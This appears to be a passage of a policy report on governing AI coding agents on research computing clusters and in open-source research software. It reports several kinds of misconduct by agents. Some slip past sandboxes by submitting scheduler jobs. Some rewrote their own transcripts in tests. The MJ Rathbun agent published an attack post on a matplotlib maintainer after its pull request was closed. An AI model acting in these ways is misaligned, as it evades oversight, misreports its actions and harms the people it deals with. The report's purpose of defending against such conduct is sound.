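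For this reason, NERSC recommends a mode called workspace-write on its Perlmutter system. In this mode, the agent can change files only in the folder where the user started it. NERSC suggests copying material from the shared project storage into a fresh folder before starting the agent. Any program the agent starts should have the same restrictions, because otherwise the agent could use that program to delete files it can't delete itself.

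Workspace-write limits what the agent can change, but at NERSC the agent can still read everything its user can read, including saved keys. A user who wants to hide those needs a stricter sandbox. The open-source tool agent-sandbox, designed for login nodes, uses Linux kernel features to hide keys and passwords from any program started inside it, and can also restrict that program's network access. Its documentation describes it as a best-effort layer with no guarantees.

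Claude Code's approval modes can allow more than their names suggest. According to the Kempner Institute, the mode that accepts edits automatically also lets the agent delete files inside the project without asking. New interactive sessions start in a separate automatic mode if it is available. In that mode, a second model blocks actions it classifies as risky. NCAR tells users never to use an automatic mode on shared systems, so an NCAR user who starts the program might break the rule without changing a setting. A policy like NCAR's should therefore tell users exactly how to start in manual mode.

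### When a container is a sandbox

The centres appear to disagree about containers. LUMI tells users to run agents in a container to control the agents' access to files, and FASRC recommends a sandbox or container where possible. But Purdue RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations* warns that a container does not isolate an agent on Purdue's clusters.

All of this advice can be correct, because a container gives a program access only to the folders connected to it, and centres choose different defaults. Purdue's containers automatically connect the user's home folder and scratch storage, with permission to change files, because researchers normally want their data there. An agent inside the container can delete those files as easily as it could outside. Purdue suggests switching off the automatic connections for stronger isolation. LUMI offers a ready-made agent environment in a container, with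 what it calls sensible defaults, so users don't have to choose the folders themselves.

Purdue reports that the sandboxes built into the harnesses are also often unavailable on shared login nodes, so it treats approval settings as the main control there. Aalto advises users to test what their sandbox blocks. A user can do this in a minute by starting a shell with the same restrictions, then trying to create an empty file in the home folder and to read a dummy key. If either attempt works, the sandbox is weaker than the user thought.

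An agent can get around many sandboxes by submitting jobs through the scheduler. The Kempner Institute tells users to exclude Slurm commands from the sandbox it describes, because they stall inside it. A submitted job runs on another node as an ordinary job, with all the user's rights, so an agent that can't delete a shared folder directly could submit a job that deletes it. The documentation for agent-sandbox describes a partial solution, in which a separate program checks each Slurm command before passing it on. By default, the agent can see and cancel only jobs from sandboxed sessions in the same project folder. A centre that adopts such a tool should also check whether submitted jobs run under restrictions.

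### Limits on login nodes

Linux control groups, or cgroups, can limit the combined processor and memory use of all of a user's processes. The limits work without anyone having to identify which processes belong to an agent.

| Limit | CSCS | Discoverer | LUMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 48 cores | 2 threads' worth | — |
| Memory | About 170 GB | 4 GB, then throttling | — |
| Threads or processes | 1,000 | 5,000 | — |
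| Processor time | 60 minutes | — | 24 hours |
| Age of a process | — | — | 336 hours |

The CSCS figures are examples, since its login nodes may have different limits, and the centre shows users how to look up the current ones. Each of the three centres limits something different. A cap on processor time stops a simulation but hardly affects an agent, which spends most of its time waiting for a model to reply. LUMI's two-week limit on any process is meant for forgotten sessions, and it would not stop most agents like those on the Harvard cluster, where the median age was 7.5 days.

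Agents are more likely to reach the cap on threads than any other limit. CSCS has found both coding agents and the editor VS Code "quite thread hungry", and VS Code tends to leave old sessions behind. At the US Argonne laboratory, ALCF warns that remote editors with AI features are especially likely to hit its process limit. New commands can then fail with an error unrelated to the user's code, and an agent may waste a long time trying to fix the code. An instruction file should therefore mention the limit.

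In an example of throttling from Discoverer, one user left Claude Code running on a login node until it held 4.23 GB of memory, slightly over the limit. The system slowed that user's processes, as intended. But Linux counts stalled processes in its load average, the usual measure of how busy a machine is, so the figure rose to about 40 on a node with 32 processor threads. The node looked heavily overloaded although its processors were not especially busy. Staff who judge load by that number alone could conclude that the limit had failed.

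### Purdue's case for existing protections

Lentner argues that centres should strengthen their existing protections, citing three accidents and what limits each one. His argument is convincing for wasted computing time but weaker for lost files.

Lentner's first example is an agent that deletes a project folder. He names two protections, confirmation prompts and root-squash, which prevents someone with administrator rights on one machine from using them on the shared file system. The agent works with the user's rights, so root-squash doesn't stop it from deleting the user's own files. That leaves only the prompt, which the user may have switched off.

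Snapshots are a better protection because they let users recover files after a mistake. Negishi copies home folders every night and keeps each copy for a week, and it keeps weekly and monthly copies for longer. Scratch storage has no backup. Purdue advises users to have agents write to scratch, which keeps them away from the home folder, but any deletion there is permanent, so the advice is good only if the agent works on copies. Sayed's separate backup, which no agent can reach, protects an institution's most important data in the same way. Sayed also reports limits on how many processes agents can start and how long they can cycle.

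Lentner's second example is an agent that uses up an allocation. Existing limits work well against this. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the cluster's per-user limit restricted large training runs to two GPUs. If such a limit covers all of a user's running jobs together, an agent left unattended for nine hours can waste at most 18 GPU-hours. With 40 one-GPU jobs running at a time, as in the overnight tuning run described earlier, it could waste up to 360 GPU-hours.

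A limit on the allocation isn't enough by itself. Negishi has a low-priority class of jobs that run free of charge on idle machines for up to four hours. An agent could resubmit a failing job in this class for weeks without reducing the project's balance. A time limit on each job is still necessary, but it doesn't stop an agent from submitting the next one. Only a limit on the number of jobs would do that. Slurm can set one for each class of job, and can also limit how many jobs from an array run at once.

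In the third example, an agent copies a secret key into its conversation. Lentner proposes giving keys few permissions and replacing them regularly, both of which usually depend on the user.

A policy can explain enforced limits without listing every number. It could read: "The centre limits processors, memory, processes and scheduler requests for each account. The limits apply to people and agents alike, and the current values are on the system status page. Users may not set up an agent to get around the limits." The last sentence covers agents that move from one login node to another whenever they reach a limit.

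### How often an agent may check the queue

Queries to the job queue show how much an enforced limit adds to a written rule. Agents often check on each job in a separate loop, and people check frequently too. On the Harvard cluster, most of the commands people typed were scheduler commands, mostly to see whether jobs had finished.

If 100 agents each watch 20 jobs and query the scheduler once a second for each job, the scheduler receives 2,000 queries a second. If every agent applies Aalto's 15-second minimum interval to each job, the rate falls to about 133 a second.

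Now suppose one agent in ten ignores the rule, perhaps because its harness never loaded the file. Those ten agents still send 200 queries a second and the other 90 send 120, for a total of 320. That is more than twice the load the centre planned for, even though 90% of the agents follow the rule.

Aalto's wording is stricter than this calculation assumes, because it sets the interval between any two calls, not just between calls about the same job. One call can list all of a user's jobs. On this reading, 100 compliant agents send fewer than seven queries a second in total.

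| What the agents do | Queries per second |
|---|---|
| All query every job once a second | 2,000 |
| All wait 15 seconds per job | 133 |
| The same, but ten agents ignore the rule | 320 |
| All make one call every 15 seconds for all their jobs | 7 |
| The same, but ten agents ignore the rule | 206 |
| One call a minute, but ten agents ignore the rule | 202 |
| One call every 15 seconds, ten ignore the rule, and the system allows two a second per account | 26 |

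Once most agents follow the rule, making it stricter barely reduces the load. The draft LUMI guide bans polling at intervals of seconds rather than minutes, which would rule out even Aalto's 15-second interval. In this example, going from 15 seconds to a minute reduces the load only from 206 to 202 queries a second, because nearly all of it comes from the ten agents that ignore both rules. A limit of two queries a second per account reduces the load to 26 queries a second, assuming each agent belongs to a different user. Even if all 100 agents ignored the rule, the limit would hold the load to 200 queries a second.

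Too many queries can overload a scheduler, and the limit depends on the machine and on what each query retrieves. The draft LUMI guide reports that polling has made Slurm unresponsive in the past. *slurmctld DoS with a simple srun loop*, a support ticket from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, describes a case without AI in which an array of only ten jobs, each starting tiny tasks in an endless loop, practically stopped the scheduling of other work.

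Since version 23.02, Slurm can limit how quickly each user sends requests. Each user has a store of tokens, which Slurm refills at a fixed rate, and every request uses one. A user can send a short burst of requests, but then has to wait for new tokens. An administrator wrote on the same ticket in July 2023 that this effectively solved the problem. By 2025, Nielsen, who runs a cluster at the Technical University of Denmark, was calling the limit a best practice.

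Rate limiting can slow down legitimate users, as Nielsen (2023) reported in *RPC rate limit support* soon after the feature appeared. Some of his researchers used software that submits 500 to 1,000 jobs at once. Even after he tried to relax the limit, the cluster accepted only about two jobs every five seconds. At that rate, 1,000 jobs take about 42 minutes to submit. Job arrays would have avoided the delay, but the researchers' software could not easily use them.

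A centre also cannot simply set a stricter limit for agents. Nielsen (2023) explained in *RPC rate limiting for different users* that Slurm applied the same settings to everyone. A centre therefore has to choose a limit that its busiest legitimate users can accept, and should test it on their workflows first. That limit would probably still stop an agent that sends 20 queries a second.

Centres can also remove the reason for polling. Zheng and colleagues suggest a service that collects the state of all jobs and notifies agents when something changes. If it made one query every 15 seconds for the whole cluster, the load would stay the same however many agents were waiting. They caution that a notice may leave out context the agent needs. For instance, Slurm lists a hung job as "running", so the agent would still have to check the job's output from time to time.

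## Detecting breaches, stopping agents and handling incidents

A limit on scheduler queries works whether a person or an agent sends them, but a ban on unsupervised agents is harder to enforce because staff first have to recognise an agent. Wharton admits that there is "not a bullet proof detection method" and that agents are probably using its systems already. Centres can still collect evidence, which is useful as long as they know its gaps.

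### Tracing a command on a login node

Zheng and colleagues traced commands on Harvard's login nodes back to the programs that started them. Such traces are probably the most direct evidence a cluster can collect, but they designed the method for statistics. It reads the process list five times a second, so a command that runs for 50 milliseconds has about a one in four chance of being recorded. They argue that these gaps should not bias their comparison, which is reasonable when counting thousands of commands. But someone investigating an incident needs to find one particular command, and deleting a small folder may take less than 50 milliseconds.

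They mention eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, as a more efficient alternative. It can report each command as it starts, so it doesn't miss those that finish quickly, but staff would have to add it to the kernel of a machine that researchers depend on.

Following the chain of parent processes also fails to link an agent to the jobs it submits. The scheduler starts each job on another node, where that chain doesn't lead back to the harness. A centre can restore the link by recording the job number whenever a harness submits a job.

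Even a complete trail shows only that a harness ran the command, not whether the user approved it, as Arizona requires.

Speed is a poor substitute for this evidence. After checking and editing their work, agents on the Harvard cluster resubmitted a job within ten minutes 37.5% of the time, compared with 24.7% for people. If both groups went through this process equally often, people would make about 40% of the fast resubmissions.

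### Recognising an agent in a web browser

A teaching system has less evidence of agent use than a login node, because it receives only page requests and whatever the page itself records. Blackboard, whose teaching platform competes with Canvas, says in *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) that an agent using a student's account looks like the student, and that no vendor can reliably detect agents on its own. It wants agent makers to sign each request cryptographically. A signature would be good evidence that an agent sent the request, but signing is voluntary, so an unsigned request could still come from an agent.

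Recording how visitors behave is more promising. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and use a forum. They ran seven browser agents 1,000 times each and had 56 students do the same tasks. Technical details of the browser were of limited use because several agents shared them, but typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from people and from one another. The resulting classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected one.

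Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on those same seven agents, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise others. The tasks also didn't include a quiz. A student who dictates answers or avoids the mouse may also look unusual.

Even an accurate detector would flag some innocent students. Suppose 300 students each take ten quizzes, agents take 5% of the 3,000 attempts, and the detector catches 95% of those but flags 1% of honest attempts. It would flag about 143 attempts by agents and 29 by people, so about one flag in six would be wrong. Such a flag might justify a conversation with the student, but not a finding of misconduct.

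### Matching the logs of approved agents

Wharton would log approved agents thoroughly so that staff could spot requests that don't come from them. Suppose a lecturer asks the university's version of ChatGPT which assignments in Canvas are late. The ChatGPT service would record who authorised the request, what they authorised, where the request went and whether it succeeded. The MCP server between ChatGPT and Canvas would record the time, the network address, the lecturer's login name, the access granted and the kinds of data the agent read. Canvas would record the final action and which agent was involved. All three would send their logs to one central store, where staff could compare them.

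| Agent service | MCP server | System reached | Wharton's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Entry | Entry | Valid request |
| No entry | Entry | Entry | Access by an agent that nobody approved |
| No entry | No entry | Entry | Access by an agent that nobody approved |
| Entry | — | No matching entry | Possible data leak, faulty set-up or breach of policy |

The third row is misleading because a lecturer who reads the page in Canvas herself also leaves an entry only in Canvas. Wharton's conclusion follows only if Canvas has already identified the request as an agent's, and Wharton says such systems cannot reliably do so. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a person's credential, every later log attributes the action to that person. Matching logs therefore works on routes built for agents but will not find an agent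 in somebody's ordinary login session.

To make this comparison, Wharton also wants a team that can read all three logs and act on them, and expects that the team's capacity may limit how many systems can admit agents. Where recording a full request would invade someone's privacy, Wharton would accept a record showing that the request and the result occurred and belong together.

If an agent runs on a personal subscription, the university has only part of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the operator of the affected service can see what the agent did, while the model's vendor holds the logs that identify the account. In one case, Hugging Face contained an autonomous attack on its infrastructure and began reconstructing what had happened, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in the evaluation that had caused the attack. A university that needs to know whose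 agent opened a class list may have to ask the vendor, which might require a legal order.

The agent's transcript can fill some of these gaps, but it is not independent evidence. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes that the agent writes the transcript into files that its own tools can modify. In tests, two of three command-line agents rewrote their transcripts when running without approval prompts. Where the transcript and the system's logs differ, staff should normally trust the logs.

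### Who may stop an agent, and when

| Centre | When staff may step in | What they may do | When the user hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | Activity looks like an autonomous or poorly supervised agent | Stop or suspend jobs, processes and sessions | Afterwards, when practical |
| Purdue RCAC | An agent affects the system or other users | Stop it | Possibly not beforehand |
| LUMI | A process is disruptive, or a login node is unstable | Terminate it | Possibly not beforehand |
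| Aalto University | A process affects stability, or the login node is unstable | Kill it | Not beforehand if the node is unstable |
| FASRC | Agents become disruptive | Introduce automatic moderation | Not stated |
| Virginia Tech | A job breaks any of the rules | Kill it | Possibly not beforehand |

Arizona gives staff the broadest power because they can act on activity that looks like an agent's, even when they cannot tell what the user intended. But they may do so only "when necessary to protect" such things as stability, security and research data, so a harmless loop that resembles an agent arguably falls outside this power. Another section lets them immediately end any workflow that is actually autonomous, harmful or not. Staff who stop a process they only suspect is an agent should therefore be able to say what they were protecting.

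Purdue avoids this difficulty because its rule covers any disruptive workload, so it doesn't matter if staff mistake a script for an agent.

At Aalto, if the login node becomes unstable, staff stop active agents before trying a reboot. They do this whether or not the agents caused the problem, so an agent using few resources may be stopped because of another user's large compilation. This is defensible, since a reboot would end everyone's sessions anyway and users have been warned.

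FASRC does not explain what its automatic moderation would involve. Slowing an agent has very different consequences from terminating it, so the centre should publish the thresholds before it turns the moderation on.

These powers are mostly for dealing with problems on the machine, not for punishing users. Virginia Tech's policy, which does not mention agents, sets out the usual escalating sanctions. Staff can kill a job at once, but users who repeatedly break the rules get formal warnings, then suspension, and in severe cases permanently lose their accounts. Arizona's process is shorter, because a single "significant" violation can lead to restrictions on access.

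The *Inappropriate Use Policy* of NLR, a US national laboratory, is gentler. After a first incident, staff contact the user, explain the problem and help to fix it. They may suspend new jobs if the effect on others is severe, but they restore access once they and the user agree on a remedy. After a second incident, staff involve the user's manager or the project's sponsor, and a third leads to a suspension of at least a month. NLR defines inappropriate use as knowing misuse that disregards earlier warnings, so an agent's first accident is unlikely to qualify.

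### The cost of stopping the wrong job

Suppose a researcher has a paper due at noon. Her script, which uses no AI, started 40 one-GPU jobs at five the previous afternoon and will submit another round when they finish. Each job takes 14 hours and saves nothing until the end. At 4 a.m. a staff member notices the repeated submissions, mistakes them for the work of an unsupervised agent and kills everything.

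The researcher loses 440 GPU-hours. If she restarts the jobs at eight, they will finish at ten in the evening, long after the deadline. If this had been a runaway agent, letting the running jobs finish would have wasted another 120 GPU-hours. Counting only computing time, killing the jobs makes sense if staff are at least 79% sure that the work is worthless, since 440 ÷ (440 + 120) is about 0.79. Staff can't be that sure from the pattern of submissions alone.

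A better option is for staff to hold the queued jobs in Slurm while the running ones finish, which prevents another wasted round and gives them time to contact the user. They can also pause a process on the login node instead of killing it, and it can usually continue later. A paused process still holds its memory, however, so staff may have to kill a process if the node is running out.

Users can help by warning staff in advance. The University of Maine encourages users to contact an administrator about scheduling jobs to meet deadlines. A centre could also ask users to tell staff before they run automation overnight and to provide a phone number.

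### Whether anyone can appeal

The agent rules at Arizona, Purdue, LUMI, Aalto and FASRC don't mention an appeal, and neither does Virginia Tech's policy. Wider university rules may provide one, and Arizona refers to them when it describes restrictions on access. LUMI's *General Terms of Use* (2026) send disputes to the District Court of Helsinki unless the user's home organisation has agreed otherwise, which is little help to a user who needs an account restored within days.

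Older computer-use rules show that an appeal can be simple. Under Stone Child College's *Right of Appeal*, people who have lost access can ask an administrator to reinstate it. Under Illinois State University's *9.2.1 Procedures for Appropriate Use Violations*, last reviewed in 2008, a named coordinator investigates, notifies the user in writing and offers a meeting, though the warning can be skipped in serious cases.

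One university's *2026 - 2027 Student Handbook* separates immediate technical action, such as suspending an account or preserving evidence, from the disciplinary decision that follows. This separation suits incidents involving agents, because staff often have to act before they know what happened.

An appeal cannot bring back a killed job, so a centre should also offer a practical remedy when it stops work by mistake. A policy could read: "If we stop your work, we will tell you why within one working day. You may ask for a review by someone who did not make the decision. If we were wrong, we will return the computing time and give the repeated jobs priority."

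### Why a user would report an agent's mistake

The user often knows more about an incident than anyone else, and Aalto makes it easy for them to come forward by offering to check the logs with them.

Lentner tells Purdue's researchers to open a ticket when an agent writes a bad job script or gives wrong advice about file systems, because "we want the failure modes visible." Purdue RCAC's *Shared Context* page also invites reports of wrong facts or missing rules in the files the centre writes for agents. One report can improve the advice for every agent that loads those files.

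Bad advice of this kind usually harms only the person who reports it. A student whose agent has deleted a colleague's data is in a harder position, because Purdue treats the agent's commands as her own. If she filed a ticket, she would in effect be admitting that she deleted the data herself.

Arizona requires help with investigations but does not promise to consider that help when deciding on restrictions. LUMI requires users to report any breach of its terms that they notice, presumably including their own, and makes them liable for damage and costs to LUMI that result from a breach. Users who know these rules have a good reason not to report a mistake that nobody else has seen.

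NLR's first step, in which staff help to fix the problem, is a better model for honest mistakes. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes a similar response, in which the researchers made a technical fix after their agent broke the login-node rule. A centre could write: "If you report an agent's mistake within one working day and keep its records, we will treat a first incident as a fault to fix, unless you ignored an earlier warning."

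### Files deleted at 2 a.m.

Suppose a doctoral student leaves an agent running on a login node to reorganise her results. At 2 a.m. it runs a clean-up command with the wrong path and deletes two terabytes of her group's shared files. Her account has permission to delete them, so the system doesn't block the command.

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Login record | The student connected the evening before | The centre |
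| Process monitor, if there is one | A harness started a deletion command | The centre |
| Storage figures | Two terabytes disappeared | The centre |
| File-system audit log, if switched on | Which account deleted which files | The centre |
| Agent's transcript | The command and the agent's stated reason | The student |
| Model provider's log | The requests behind the command | The provider |

Purdue's routine logs include the applications people run, the storage they use and the contents of their job scripts. If an agent deleted files, those logs would show that storage use had fallen, but perhaps not which files were gone. A centre that wants to reconstruct deletions has to switch on an audit log beforehand.

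If an agent deletes a large amount of research data at 2 a.m., while the account holder is asleep, probably nobody will act. LUMI's *Technical and Organisational Measures* (2026) describes automated monitoring that reports disruptions and anomalies to administrators, but a large deletion can look like ordinary tidying. Arizona's power to protect research data would clearly cover the incident, and Purdue's would if losing files counts as affecting other users. LUMI and Aalto write mainly about stability, which the deletion doesn't affect. FASRC expects the account holder to stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly, which isn't possible while they are asleep. None of the five centres' agent rules gives a phone number to call at night.

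Meanwhile, the agent may keep working. If it notices that files are missing, it might recreate some under the same names, and the group could mistake the new files for the originals.

*MSU AUP and ICER Guidelines*, from Michigan State University's computing centre, requires anyone who thinks another user is causing problems to report it to staff and forbids them from contacting that user directly. This protects people from amateur investigations, but read literally, it also stops someone who finds a folder empty from asking a student in the same lab whether her agent was running. A policy should let members of a group ask each other such questions.

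The deletion also looks like a break-in. Louisiana State University (LSU) lists the deletion of files "not done by you" among the signs that someone has taken over an account. It tells users to notify the help desk immediately, leave the remaining files unchanged and, if possible, stop using the account. This is good advice for the group too, since nobody yet knows what happened. But LSU may suspend an account without notice if it suspects a takeover. The student could then not log in to fetch the transcript, so staff should pause the agent and copy its transcript first.

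The group's chance of recovering its files depends mostly on where it kept them. Brigham Young University's *Acceptable Usage Policy* provides for backups of group home storage but not of group scratch storage. LUMI backs up neither its project storage nor its scratch storage. Brigham Young also treats files in a group folder as the group's property, and its staff may refuse to delete them for one member unless the group owner agrees, but an agent running under that member's account doesn't need the owner's permission to delete them.

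The rules on who must be told about an incident have gaps and vary between institutions. Case Western Reserve University requires users to report security incidents promptly, and gives unauthorised access and data breaches as examples. The agent had authorised access and leaked no data, so the student could honestly conclude that she need not report the incident. Virginia Tech may notify the principal investigator of a major infraction, while NLR would not involve a manager or sponsor until a second incident.

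None of these policies requires anyone to tell the people who lost their files. LSU promises to notify users after staff have looked at their data in an emergency, so the student might be told that staff had read her files before her labmates find out that theirs are gone.

A centre could cover most of this with one clause: "If an agent deletes or changes other people's files, stop it, leave the files alone and call the emergency number. Staff will copy the transcript and the system logs before they suspend an account. By the end of the next working day, the centre will tell the PI and everyone who may have lost files, even if nobody broke a rule."

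A centre without night staff could add an alarm that pauses an account's processes when they delete, say, 100,000 files from a group folder within ten minutes. This would sometimes interrupt people clearing out old data, but they would only have to wait until morning to continue.

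## Setting rules for agents that contribute to research software

Research software projects often can't find out whose account an agent used, as computing centre staff can when an agent deletes files on a cluster. Most of these projects are open source, so anyone can read the code and propose a change. On GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, contributors do this by opening a pull request. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reviews it, asks for corrections and decides whether to merge it. The contributor needs only a GitHub account, so if an agent is using that account, the maintainer may not know who is responsible for it.

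### What an unchecked contribution costs

The maintainers of LLVM, a project that develops software for building compilers, used to review almost any change a stranger sent, because sending one suggested that the person might become a regular contributor. During 2025 they saw more nuisance contributions made with language models and responded with a formal policy, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The policy calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the change is worth to the project.

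Suppose a maintainer could fix a small fault in 20 minutes but needs 40 minutes to review a beginner's attempt. The project loses 20 minutes on that change but gains back many times that if the beginner stays. Many projects therefore leave some easy faults for newcomers. LLVM forbids the use of AI tools on these tasks, as does the *Policy on generative AI* of silx, a library for analysing synchrotron data. If an agent does the work, the maintainer still spends 40 minutes reviewing it, but no newcomer learns from the task.

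Agents remove the effort that used to limit how many changes one person could propose. If each pull request takes 40 minutes to review, an agent that opened one an hour over a 48-hour weekend would create 32 hours of work for reviewers without any work by its operator.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions. In the part of his post quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he said the project had therefore begun to require a human in the loop who could show that they understood any new code.

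That month, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request offering a minor speed improvement. The request was for a task labelled "Good first issue", as Willison (2026) points out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh recognised the contributor as an AI agent and closed the request. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then researched Shambaugh's background, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. The agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him and linked to the post in a reply to the closed request.

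Shambaugh examined the account's public activity in a later post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. He considers this good evidence that the agent acted autonomously. The pattern is hard to explain if a person was typing, but somebody could still have told the agent to retaliate, as Shambaugh acknowledged at the time.

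The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts. Scheduled tasks made it look for projects, write code and open pull requests. The operator sent it short messages such as "What code did you fix?", and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. According to a Slashdot report, Shambaugh believes this and puts the chance that a human was posing as the AI at 5%. But an anonymous statement is hard to check, and the operator had reason to play down any involvement.

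The operator also published the agent's personality file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, as well as permission to edit the file. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the text was, with none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Somebody who wanted only a confident coding assistant could have written much of it. The file also included an instruction not to be "an asshole", but this evidently didn't prevent the agent from behaving badly.

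Matplotlib's rule worked, since the maintainer closed the agent's pull request and kept the code out. The harm came from a post on the agent's website, where the project had no authority, and the agent then ran for another six days. According to Longterm Wiki, Matplotlib was one of 26 projects the agent had copied to work on, mostly software for computational chemistry and scientific Python. A ban at one project would therefore have left it plenty of others.

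Shambaugh compares this with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, which published quotes from him that an AI tool had invented. The reporter apologised, the site issued a statement, and readers knew whom to blame. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on MJ Rathbun, and Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their operators. Tracing this agent might have been slow even with a legal order, because its operator rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

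### Who has to open the pull request

NumPy, the library that most scientific Python programs use for arrays of numbers, bans pull requests that an agent submits autonomously. Under NumPy's *AI Policy*, as of June 2026, contributors must understand and be able to explain their code and the existing code it relates to. They may not use AI to write the pull request description or to talk to maintainers, except for translation and grammar. NumPy based most of this on the policy of SciPy, a related library. Some contributors wanted SciPy to go further. In *A policy on generative AI assisted contributions*, a discussion of the SciPy policy, one participant opposed any generative AI on ethical grounds and because of pending lawsuits.

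Palaeoverse, a project that makes software for palaeontologists, accepts AI-generated code if the contributor has reviewed it and run the project's tests. Under Palaeoverse's *AI policy*, a human must do everything else, including writing the documentation.

Other projects closely follow the Linux kernel's practices, although the kernel is not research software. Its developers let an AI assistant find a fault, write a fix, test it and identify the right maintainers. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel documentation, requires the assistant to leave the result for a person to review, and the assistant "must never send anything itself".

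These rules differ on a common case. Suppose a doctoral student asks Claude Code to fix a fault, reads the change carefully, and clicks "yes" when the harness asks whether it may open the pull request. LLVM bans agents that act in its spaces "without human approval", so she has probably complied. Palaeoverse requires a human to open the request, so she has probably broken its rule, and the kernel rule also excludes what she did. NumPy's ban covers only autonomous submission, but a later sentence requires a human to check the code and submit the request. A project that cares only whether someone has read the change should use LLVM's wording.

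| Project | May an agent submit by itself? | What contributors must disclose | What maintainers may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | No | — | Close the request, as in February |
| NumPy | No | Tools, how they were used, and which code or text is AI-generated | Reject undisclosed or poor AI work |
| silx | No | The tool and the part it was used for | — |
| Palaeoverse | No | Which code is AI-generated | — |
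| LLVM | No, with one exception | Substantial AI-generated content | Ask for justification, then have the discussion locked |
| Linux kernel | No | Tools, prompts and the parts affected | Reject without detailed review |

### Judging the code instead of its author

About a quarter of commenters on the matplotlib dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder. If a change makes the software faster, it can seem petty to refuse it because of who wrote it.

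Jehudi (2026) made a more careful version of this argument when Apache NuttX, an operating system for small devices, voted on copying matplotlib's AI policy word for word. Jehudi called automatic submission by an agent a natural next step, and proposed wording that would penalise low-value contributions while "keeping the path open for good use." But a maintainer has to read a contribution to find out whether it has value. A ban on unattended submissions saves that work by letting the maintainer close them without reading the code.

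The objection is stronger where a machine can check the result. LLVM cites the example of a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that verifies compiler changes, and calls this a strong signal of correctness. Its project council also approved in advance one bot that uses language models to maintain a particular set of build files, so maintainers know what the bot will send them and whom to ask about it. A research group that wants an agent to keep its own software up to date could use the same arrangement.

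Automated review might also reduce the time people spend reviewing agents' contributions. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the kernel project now has a review bot called Sashiko, and that developers have secured a budget to run several models from the leading companies on each patch. LLVM, by contrast, bans review tools that publish comments no human has checked. If automated review becomes reliable, the demand on reviewers' time will be a weaker reason to exclude agents, but a project would still need someone with the right to license the code.

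### What a signature can establish

Each contributor to the Linux kernel adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation forbids agents to add this line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who signs must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

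A signature does not prove that the signer exists. The name MJ Rathbun, for instance, would have passed a program's check for plausible names. According to Longterm Wiki, it refers to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans at the Smithsonian Institution and died in 1943.

The signer may also promise more than anyone can verify. NumPy makes contributors responsible for ensuring that AI-generated code does not infringe copyright. LLVM adds that regenerating copyrighted material with an AI tool does not remove the copyright. The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches researchers to program, uses almost the same sentence and refers breaches to its conduct committee. But a model can reproduce someone else's code without attribution, and a contributor who has never seen the original will not recognise it. The signature is still useful because the project knows whom to contact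 if the copyright owner complains, but it is less clear whether punishing that person would be fair.

A project can ask contributors to explain their changes, as matplotlib does, but a language model can also write a fluent explanation. Such requirements work best on people who expect to deal with the project again and would be embarrassed to be caught breaking them.

### Why the kernel dropped its disclosure tag

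Linux kernel developer Sasha Levin once submitted a patch written entirely by a language model without disclosing this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*. Other developers reviewed and tested the patch, but it slowed the system down. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, admitted that they had not reviewed it properly, partly because it wasn't labelled as AI-generated.

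At a meeting of Linux maintainers in late 2025, Levin pushed for written rules, and the participants agreed that contributors should disclose their tools. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that the rules appeared with Linux 7.0. Contributors were to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the model version.

Kernel developers soon disagreed about what the line was for. On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", arguing that the name gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, recalled two reasons for including the name. Developers could find the affected changes if a court ruled against a particular model, or if a model turned out to produce a certain type of security flaw. He could not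 say whether either would ever prove useful, and he accepted Brauner's patch. The September version of the documentation asks only for "Assisted-by: LLM".

In October, Levin proposed dropping the line. Only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers believed AI use was much more widespread, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. By early November, the published rules no longer mentioned the line.

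Maintainers could infer very little from the absence of an AI label. If half of the changes had involved AI, for example, about 44% of the unlabelled ones would have too. A maintainer who looked more closely only at labelled changes would have missed four out of five AI-assisted changes.

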